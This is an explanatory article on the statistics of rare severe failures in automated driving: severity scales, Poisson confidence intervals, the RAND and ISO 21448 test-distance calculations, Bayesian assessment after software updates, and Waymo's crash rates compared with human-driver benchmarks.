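# Assessing rare severe failures of machine systems under adversarial and unusual inputs

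## What is a rare severe failure, and why does it matter for a technology used by everyone?

A rare severe failure causes death, serious injury or comparable harm, and occurs too seldom for ordinary testing to measure its rate. The term applies to any product that a whole population uses, from a vaccine to the software that drives a taxi. Such failures matter because a product's total harm is its rate of harm per use multiplied by its exposure, which is the amount of use over which one counts failures, such as doses given or miles driven. A drug that kills one patient in a million will look harmless in any single clinic, but it will kill about 300 people if 300 million take it.

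Road deaths follow the same arithmetic. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), 36,640 people died in US traffic crashes in 2025. Americans drove about 3.32 trillion miles that year, which gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death for every 91 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 7,500 years to cover that distance. For the first half of 2026, the agency estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), though the rate tends to be lower early in the year. In 2025 it was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

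Suppose that driving software has a fault that kills one person per billion miles. A developer that tests the software for ten million miles has a 99 percent chance of seeing no deaths. If every vehicle in the country ran that software, the fault would kill about 3,300 people a year.

### Ordinary conditions, unusual situations and adversarial inputs

Ordinary conditions, which engineers also call benign conditions, are the situations a system meets most of the time, when nobody is trying to make it fail. A car that follows light traffic down a dry, well-marked street at noon is in ordinary conditions.

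An unusual situation is one that is rare in the system's training and test data and arises without anyone intending harm, such as a mattress sliding off the truck in front of the car. An adversarial input is one that a person has chosen or altered to make the system fail. For example, someone might put stickers on a stop sign, in a pattern worked out in advance, so that the car's camera software classifies it as a speed-limit sign.

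An adversarial input can look much like an unusual situation, but someone creates it intending to make the system fail. For example, snow can hide a stop sign by chance, and a person can hide one deliberately with stickers. The person can also try different patterns until one works.

### Automated driving systems and where they operate

An automated driving system is hardware and software that do all of the driving, at least under stated conditions. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A human drives at Levels 0 to 2, with or without help from software, and an automated driving system drives at Levels 3 to 5. A Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over on request, a Level 4 system needs nobody as long as it stays within its stated conditions, and a Level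 5 system has no such limits.

Driverless taxis such as Waymo's, which have covered more than 100 million miles with no human driver aboard, are at Level 4. The level describes the feature in use, not the car, so a car can change level during a trip. Calculating a feature's failure rate therefore requires counting only the miles on which that feature was driving.

The stated conditions make up the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which the developer designed the system. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online glossary, gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a single neighborhood in good weather. Developers can also exclude certain maneuvers or road layouts. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* explains that a vehicle may have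 to avoid left turns or roundabouts.

Restricting where and when a self-driving car operates removes some hard conditions, but many unusual situations remain. A developer can exclude snow and highways, for example, but a mattress can still fall onto a permitted street in clear weather.

### How police grade severity

US police grade the injuries in a crash on a five-step scale called KABCO, after its letter codes. Utah Highway Safety Office's *Injury Severity Levels from Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes and Harmful Event* reproduces the national definitions, which run as follows from mildest to worst:

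- **O, no apparent injury:** nobody has reason to think the person came to bodily harm.
- **C, possible injury:** the person limps, or complains of pain or nausea, but has no visible wound.
- **B, suspected minor injury:** bruises, abrasions or small cuts are evident at the scene.
- **A, suspected serious injury:** for example a broken arm or leg, significant burns, paralysis, or unconsciousness on leaving the scene.
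- **K, fatal injury:** the person dies within 30 days of the crash.

Grades A and K count as severe. Injuries are labeled "suspected" because, as NHTSA notes, KABCO records the judgment of the investigating police officers, whereas the medical scale that researchers often prefer is based on anatomy. An officer can miss an internal injury but is less likely to miss a death, and the police revise the grade to K if a victim dies within 30 days of the crash.

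Crashes become much rarer as they become more severe. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) estimates that there were 6.18 million police-reported crashes that year, of which 1.68 million injured someone without killing anyone. Another 36,297 were fatal. Over the year's 3.29 trillion miles of driving, there was about one reported crash every 530,000 miles, one non-fatal injury crash every 2 million miles and one fatal crash every 91 million miles. A test program may therefore run long enough to measure the rate of minor crashes precisely and still record no deaths.

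### Expected harm per mile

Conditions, failures and severity fit together in one formula:

**expected harm per mile = Σ (frequency × failure chance × severity)**

The sign Σ means the sum of the products for all conditions. *Frequency* is how often the condition arises per mile. *Failure chance* is the probability that the system fails when the condition arises. *Severity* is the average harm from such a failure, which can be measured in deaths or on a scale that also gives weight to injuries. The conditions must not overlap, or the sum would count some harm twice.

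In this example, the numbers are invented, each mile belongs to one kind of condition, and severity is the number of deaths per failure.

| Condition | Frequency | Failure chance | Severity | Expected deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | nearly every mile | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Unusual situations | 1 mile in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial inputs | 1 mile in 10 million | 1 in 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
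| All conditions | | | | 1.2 |

This imaginary system is slightly more dangerous than the average American driver. Suppose its developer tests it for ten million miles. On average, the test will produce ten failures in ordinary conditions and one in an unusual situation. It will include about one mile with an adversarial input, and only if somebody attacks a test vehicle. The expected number of deaths is 0.12, so probably nobody will die. The developer will have a list of mostly mild failures from ordinary driving, which accounts for one sixth of the system's expected deaths.

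Fixing what is on that list helps less than it seems to. If engineers cut the chance of failure in ordinary conditions to a tenth, total failures in the next ten million miles drop from about 11.5 to 2.5, and the system looks more than four times better. But expected deaths fall by only 15 percent, from 1.2 to 1.02 per 100 million miles.

Ordinary testing measures frequency better than it measures the other two terms, at least for conditions that nobody creates on purpose. A fleet of vehicles can log how often it meets rain, roadworks or an ambulance, and every encounter adds to the data whether or not anything goes wrong. Estimates of frequency are much less reliable for adversarial inputs, because these depend on what people decide to do. A test period without attacks is poor evidence that nobody will attack the system once it is worth attacking.

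Testing is weakest at estimating the chance of failure. The estimate is good for ordinary conditions because the system drives millions of miles in them. For a situation that occurs once in ten million miles, a developer may have only one or two encounters, too few to tell a failure chance of 1 in 10 from one of 1 in 1,000. Worse, the sum includes all conditions, even those nobody has thought to list.

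Tests seldom produce a severe crash, but researchers can estimate severity from decades of human crash records, which link the speed and type of a collision to the injuries that follow. These records are less reliable as a guide when a machine fails in ways that people rarely do. When automated vehicles cannot interpret a situation, they most often stop, according to Issues in Science and Technology, and more than half of the automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported in California in 2018 involved a rear-end collision. A stop that leads to minor damage on a city street could kill someone on a freeway or at a railroad crossing.

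### Counting rare events

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and has no fatal crash. Is it safer than human drivers? The standard tool for such questions is the Poisson model, which applies to events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If *m* is the expected number of events (the rate times the exposure), the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them is

**P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!**

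where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Human drivers had 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in 2024. (It is better to count crashes than deaths, because two people who die in the same car do not die independently.) For a fleet that is exactly as safe as those drivers, *m* over 100 million miles is 1.1. The formula then gives a 33 percent chance of no fatal crash, 37 percent of one, 20 percent of two and 10 percent of three or more. So an average fleet gets a spotless record one time in three by luck alone.

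In practice, analysts know the count and have to estimate the rate. Suppose a fleet has had three fatal crashes in 100 million miles. The best single estimate is 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human figure, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. A confidence interval is a range calculated from data by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. If many fleets each drove 100 million miles and analysts calculated an interval for each one this way, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate for their fleet. The 95 percent describes how often the method works over many uses, not the probability that the true rate lies between 0.6 and 8.8 in this case, although people often read it that way.

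Since the human rate of 1.10 lies well inside the interval, three crashes don't show whether the fleet is worse than human drivers. With 30 fatal crashes in a billion miles, the estimate would still be 3 per 100 million, but the interval would narrow to between 2.0 and 4.3, and the fleet would very probably be worse. For human drivers nationwide, with 36,297 fatal crashes in a year, the same method gives an interval of only about 1 percent either side of the estimate, so nearly all of the statistical uncertainty in such a comparison comes from the machine's short record.

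The interval accounts only for chance. If all 100 million miles were driven on dry streets in one sunny city, it describes only the rate on dry streets in that city. Human drivers' death rates also vary a good deal by place. NHTSA estimates 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island for 2025 and 1.59 in New Mexico. Rates also change with circumstances. In the second quarter of 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans drove far fewer miles than in the same quarter of 2019, but almost exactly as many died on the roads, so the death rate rose from 1.09 to 1.43 per 100 million miles.

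### One program in every vehicle

The Poisson model also assumes that events are independent, which is a fair approximation for human drivers. Crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30 percent of US road deaths in 2024, according to NHTSA. But those drivers got drunk separately, so one driver's mistake in Ohio does not make a stranger in Texas more likely to make the same mistake that night.

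Every vehicle in a software-driven fleet runs the same program, so if the program misjudges a certain kind of trailer, every vehicle will misjudge it until the developer changes the code. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many units fail at once because they share a fault or a dependency. The dependency may be outside the vehicle, such as a data connection or a city's traffic lights, and fleets of driverless taxis have already stopped together for this reason.

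An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. If 1,000 vehicles each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, and they fail independently, about one fails per day. The chance of ten or more failing on the same day is less than one in a million. If instead they all share a fault that some citywide condition triggers on one day in 1,000, the average is still one failure per day, but all 1,000 vehicles fail on the same day. A test of this second fleet lasting a few months would most likely record no failures. Expected harm per mile is the same in both fleets, but hospitals and emergency services would struggle far more with the second.

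Shared software also lets a developer that learns from one crash correct every vehicle, which nobody can do with human drivers. But an update that fixes one fault can introduce another just as widely, and it makes the miles already recorded weaker evidence of how the current software will perform. Shared software helps attackers too, because they can use an input that works on one vehicle against the rest.

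## How much failure-free driving would show that a system is safe?

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a one-in-three chance of covering 100 million miles without a fatal crash, so a clean record of that length proves little. Luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the record grows. Under the Poisson model, a system that fails at a rate *r* per mile has a probability of e⁻ʳⁿ of driving *n* miles with no failure. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *r* needs enough miles to bring that probability down to 5 percent. For any level of confidence, setting e⁻ʳⁿ equal to 1 − confidence and solving for *n* gives

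**miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / rate**

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the distance is about three divided by the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse: after *n* miles with no failure, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. Thirty million clean miles support a claim of less than one failure per 10 million miles, even if the system is really far better than that. For 99 percent confidence the three becomes 4.6, and for 50 percent it becomes 0.7.

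The 95 percent describes the test method, as it does for confidence intervals. A system that fails more often than the limit allows would pass at most one time in twenty.

### The RAND calculation

The best-known use of the formula is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND. They asked how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive to be compared with human drivers, using the US rates for 2013 as benchmarks. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

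| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

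The first row uses the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

For the second row, the tester has to see failures to estimate their rate. With *x* failures, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimated rate. Getting this down to 20 percent takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive.

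The third row depends on the gap between two rates. If human drivers have a rate *h* and the fleet's true rate is *f*, then

**miles needed = f × (1.645 / (h − f))²**

With *f* 20 percent below *h*, this comes to about 5 billion miles. But a fleet that was 20 percent safer would have only an even chance of showing that it was safer over that distance. To raise the chance to 80 percent, Kalra and Paddock replace 1.645 with 2.487, which gives 11 billion miles. Because the gap between *f* and *h* is squared, smaller improvements take many more miles to confirm. Confirming a 5 percent improvement with the same 80 percent chance would take 215 billion miles.

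The 275 million miles is a minimum, and many safe systems would fail the test of driving that far without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22 percent chance of none. Even a fleet ten times safer than human drivers would fail about one time in four. The human rate is also less certain than the calculation assumes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock note that accounting for uncertainty in the rate would require even more miles.

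They concluded that developers cannot establish safety from deaths and injuries by test-driving before release. The long test times assume a hundred cars. After release, 10,000 cars driving at the same pace could cover 275 million miles in 46 days, but the public would be sharing the road with them before their safety was proven.

### Do the billion-mile figures rest on a bad approximation?

Mobileye also estimated that it would take 30 billion miles to show a 99.9 percent improvement on human drivers, and Volvo estimated 5 billion miles to show a 50 percent improvement. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that these estimates and RAND's all use the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

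Young's alternative, taken from epidemiology, is to divide the fleet's rate of fatal crashes by the human rate, calculate an upper 95 percent confidence limit for that ratio, and accept the fleet if the limit is below 1. Young calculates the limit with the mid-P method, which is designed for small counts. Young applied the criterion to records with zero to ten fatal crashes, using data from companies such as Waymo and Tesla. In California, the United States as a whole and China, the fleets needed only millions of miles to meet it. In Sweden they needed 1.9 billion, because human drivers there have so few fatal crashes.

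Young is right that the bell curve misleads when deaths are few, but the error makes the required distance too short. For a fleet 90 percent safer than human drivers, the RAND formula for improvements gives about 31 million miles. That is too few, because even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive 275 million miles, a figure that does not depend on the bell curve. For the 20 percent improvement that Kalra and Paddock use as their main example, the formula gives 5 billion miles, over which the fleet would have about 43 deaths. The curve fits fairly well with that many deaths, and an exact Poisson calculation gives about 5.8 billion miles.

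The mid-P method itself accounts for a small part of the disagreement. It counts only half the probability of the observed result, so the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death is 2.3 divided by the death rate, instead of 3 divided by that rate. At the 2013 human rate this is 211 million miles, and a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass one time in ten.

The estimates differ mostly because Kalra and Paddock were planning a trial for a fleet slightly safer than human drivers, whereas Young was judging records with few or no fatal crashes. Hundreds of millions of miles can be enough to prove that a fleet is far safer than human drivers, but proving that it is 20 percent safer will probably take billions by either method.

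### The stopping rule in ISO 21448

Carmakers meet the zero-failure formula in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, for example because its software misreads what its sensors detect. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace how an annex to the standard applies it to automatic emergency braking. The hazard is a car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind. The annex takes human drivers' rate of rear-end collisions as the most that would be acceptable, and then sets the test distance at

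**−ln(α) / acceptable rate**

where α is the tolerated chance of passing a system that is not good enough. Since α is 1 − confidence, this is the formula from the start of the section.

Engineers stop the test once the car has covered that distance without braking needlessly. If it brakes needlessly before then, it has failed, and they may have to modify the system and start a new test. They may not make up for the failure by driving further. Suppose that after one failure a developer extended the test to the distance required for a test designed to allow one failure. A system exactly at the limit would then have a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent, and further extensions would raise that chance again.

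The formula assumes, as the Poisson model does, that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, so the system and its surroundings must not change during the test. The routes must also represent real use, including situations that nobody has listed in advance. Large fleets can make this harder because they finish so quickly. Ten thousand cars could complete the 275 million miles in 46 days, but they would cover only one season and might never encounter a citywide power cut. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives the confidence that an assessor can still claim when the outcome of one mile may depend on that of the previous mile.

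The standard also offers ways to shorten the test. Most needless braking hurts nobody. If only one such event in 100 leads to a collision, engineers can accept 100 times as many events as collisions, and the test becomes 100 times shorter, but they then need separate evidence for the one-in-100 figure. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce test distance and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace road testing.

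For systems that do all of the driving, the same derivation gives distances too long to drive before release. A draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much road testing for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems, in which a human still drives. That amount may be sensible engineering practice, but it is not derived from the formula, so it does not provide the formula's 95 percent confidence.

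### The same limit in aircraft software

Software engineers had reached this conclusion more than 20 years before the RAND report. Civil aviation authorities required catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to occur less than once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined how far failure-free testing could support such a claim. They found that for an observer with no earlier knowledge, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. The observer would therefore have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to give it a 50:50 chance of running for another billion.

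In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

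Developers would struggle to avoid the wait by fixing faults and projecting the improvement forward, because frequent faults show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. Such projections use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the intervals between past failures. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the average interval between failures that the program had reached by then. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average interval reached by then. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to six experimental programs and projected it to the reliability that an aircraft needs. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

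Cars are an easier case than aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the 2013 death rate from human driving was about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours. That is just outside the range Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable, which begins at one failure per 10 million hours. A car fleet three times safer than human drivers would fall within that range.

Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their basic message but pointed out that they had never set a fixed limit beyond which nobody could validate software. Other writers had credited them with one, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much a test can prove depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do. Faster computers had made long simulated tests possible, but the doubt then is whether the simulator and the program that checks its results are correct.

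### Adding evidence from before the road test

If test miles alone are too few, an assessor can try to use Bayesian statistics to combine them with other evidence, such as simulation results or the verification of a simple backup system that stops the car. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution, and when a test has produced no failures, the result depends heavily on which prior the assessor picks.

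Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the assessor's prior belief. The assessor states what the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some target. The method then finds the prior distribution that fits this statement and gives the least confidence after the test, and the assessor claims only that level of confidence.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to the RAND problem. Suppose a developer designed a car to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor is 90 percent confident before road testing that the car meets that goal. The assessor needs 95 percent confidence in a much weaker claim, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

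The least favorable prior puts the whole 90 percent on a car that only just meets the design target and the other 10 percent on a car barely worse than a human driver. The second car is the most pessimistic choice for that 10 percent because, of all the cars worse than a human driver, it is the hardest to detect. A terrible car would soon kill someone, so a clean record would quickly rule it out.

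Now suppose the fleet drives 69 million miles without a death. A car at the design target had a 99 percent chance of doing so, and a car at the human rate had a 47 percent chance. Multiplying each by its prior probability gives 0.893 for the first car (0.90 × 0.99) and 0.047 for the second (0.10 × 0.47). The first is 95 percent of the total, so 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of the RAND figure. In general,

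**miles needed = ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (limit − target)**

where *c* is the confidence wanted after the test, *θ* is the confidence before it, and the limit and target are rates per mile. If the assessor starts with 10 percent confidence instead of 90, the answer rises to 476 million miles. The method matches RAND's 275 million when the assessor starts at about 50 percent.

The reduction in required miles therefore comes entirely from the prior evidence, and a single death can eliminate it. For a stricter claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the same assessor would need about 186 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that one death raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles. Much of that increase depends on the assumption that the best conceivable car would kill one person per 10¹⁵ miles through hardware failure, which nobody can check closely.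 The least favorable prior then puts the 90 percent probability on this nearly perfect car, and a single death is very strong evidence against it. If the best conceivable rate were one death per 10¹² miles, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion miles.

The level of detail in the test log also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log records the monitor's failures but not which kind they were, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

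The larger difficulty is justifying the 90 percent. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) discuss this in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, an earlier version of the same work. They think backup systems that do not rely on machine learning can provide part of the justification, because engineers can verify these systems by conventional means. They call the rest an unsolved problem.

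### Does a software update reset the count?

Developers change their software often, and they can hardly avoid it after a fatal crash. On the strict view, each change resets the count of failure-free miles to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes this view, treating test miles as evidence only about the software version tested, and acknowledges that frequent updates may make the necessary testing infeasible. The underlying reason, which Littlewood and Strigini gave in 1993, is that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

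An improving trend across earlier versions doesn't remove this problem. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human took over from the software. The models predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement, which is useful for planning tests. But the latest update might have broken the trend, and the models could not reflect that until the next disengagement occurred.

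The opposite view is that miles driven before an update still count in full. One argument for it is that a separate safety system, unchanged by the update, may keep the overall failure rate roughly constant. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, since new driving software will give the safety system different problems to catch.

Their own method lies between the two. The assessor states how confident she is that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the least favorable prior does the rest. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles of the earlier example. The new version then needs this many of its own to support the same claim:

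| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | none |
| 99 percent | about 19 million |
| 80 percent | about 170 million |

One percent of doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one adds 19 million miles to the failure-free driving required. At 80 percent confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the old version started with 90 percent confidence that it met the design target, while the new one starts only with the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. The assessor could ignore the old record and start afresh at 69 million miles, but only by justifying that 90 percent confidence again for the new software.

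In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao wrote that common practice was still to count earlier evidence either in full or not at all after a change, and they proposed counting part of it. In their example, the software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. Adverse conditions make up 14 percent of traffic situations in winter and 9 percent in summer, which they take as grounds for 90 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe in summer. A thousand failure-free winter situations then replace about 120 failure-free summer ones.

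Assessors can use weather and traffic records to make that kind of judgment about a change of season, but judging how closely a retrained driving program resembles the previous one is much harder. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that engineers had no convincing way to measure the similarity of two programs, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Until assessors can justify a figure for their confidence that an update has made nothing worse, they have no firm basis for deciding how many of the miles driven before it to count.

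## What does the road record of driverless cars show?

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not establish a car's safety before release. Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo has since driven enough on public roads to allow a comparison with human drivers after release. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety website, Waymo compares its cars' crashes with a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers adjusted to reflect driving similar to Waymo's.

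| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

These figures include crashes that other people caused. The gap is widest at intersections, where Waymo's cars were in 15 crashes that injured someone, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It is much narrower for rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with 169 expected. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

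### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, more than triple the 69 it reported in 2024, according to the L.A. Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Its driverless mileage in Los Angeles grew more than sixfold over the same period.

Crash rates can mislead too, because companies and human drivers don't report the same kinds of crashes. The Standing General Order, the federal order on crash reporting, long required Waymo to report even a scrape. Human drivers often report nothing, and NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, because its records of these are easier to compare with those for human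 drivers.

The benchmark starts from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets and drops freeways from both sides of the comparison. It then weights the human crash rate in each part of a county by the share of its own miles driven there:

**benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in an area × human crash rate in that area)**

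Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a county's suburbs and 6 downtown, and do 90 percent of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.4. But a taxi fleet that does half its driving downtown is compared with a benchmark of 4, the rate human drivers would have if they drove where the taxis do.

For crashes with any injury, Waymo also corrects the human benchmark for the 32 percent of crashes that go unreported. It divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The 32 percent figure is a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ in Waymo's cities. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any unreported human crashes of those kinds make the benchmark too low and understate Waymo's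 reduction.

The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo's count goes up by one each time one of its cars is in a crash, so it should be compared with the crashed-vehicle rate. Comparing it with the crash rate would make Waymo look almost twice as bad relative to the benchmark.

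Many of these choices follow the RAVE checklist, recommendations for after-the-fact studies of automated driving that researchers from Waymo, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and other organizations published in 2025. It recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because miles per crash can make unequal improvements look equal. A fleet that goes 1 million miles between crashes, where humans go 750,000, has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile. A fleet that goes 500,000 miles, where humans go 250,000, has 50 percent fewer. Both improve on humans by 250,000 miles per crash.

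### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was sitting in a legal parking space. Police databases don't count such vehicles either, so including them only for Waymo would be unfair. But the no-contact rule can remove a crash that a Waymo helped to cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one from October 2025. A routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

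Such cases seem to be uncommon. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag, and the Waymo was untouched in only two of them.

The count of serious injuries also has gaps. Waymo starts with the crashes it reported to the federal government as serious or fatal and requests the police report for each. It counts a crash if the police graded anyone's injuries A or K, the two severe grades on the KABCO scale. If the police report doesn't arrive in time, Waymo marks the crash "unknown" and leaves it out for the moment. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, that the federal severity categories don't correspond directly to police grades. The procedure could therefore also miss a crash in which Waymo reported an injury as moderate but the police graded it A. The human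 benchmark comes straight from police grades, so it has neither gap.

### Three serious crashes against 58 expected

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark predicts, a reduction of 94.8 percent. That works out at 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's city figures imply the following split.

| Area | Rider-only miles | Expected serious crashes | Actual |
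|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 32.6 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 |

Atlanta's clean record means little by itself, since average human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of matching it. The combined record of the five areas is stronger evidence.

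With so few crashes, the exact Poisson method is the right one for a confidence interval. The upper limit is the expected number *m* at which a count of three or fewer would have only a 2.5 percent chance:

**e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025**

This gives *m* = 8.77. The lower limit is 0.62, the value of *m* at which three or more crashes would have a 2.5 percent chance. Dividing both limits by 58 gives 1 to 15 percent of the human rate, so the 95 percent interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 percent.

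The calculation treats the benchmark as exact, which is reasonable for chance error because the human rate is based on billions of miles. Errors in how the benchmark was built are a bigger worry, but the expected number would have to be more than six times too high before the interval included no difference. If Waymo's count missed as many serious crashes as it found, the true number would be 6 against an expected 58, a 90 percent reduction with an interval of 77 to 96 percent.

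The evidence is solid that Waymo's cars are in far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of streets, but the exact size of the reduction is less certain.

### Deaths

By early October 2026, three fatal crashes had involved a driverless Waymo, and the company did not appear to be at fault in any of them, according to the L.A. Times. The first was a collision in San Francisco between at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo, which Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* dates to January 19, 2025. In the second, in Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the rider and drove off. That account comes from Waymo, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). In the third, in Dallas in August 2026,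 a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police, as reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A crash in Phoenix on November 16 may be a fourth. It involved two Waymo cars and left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*.

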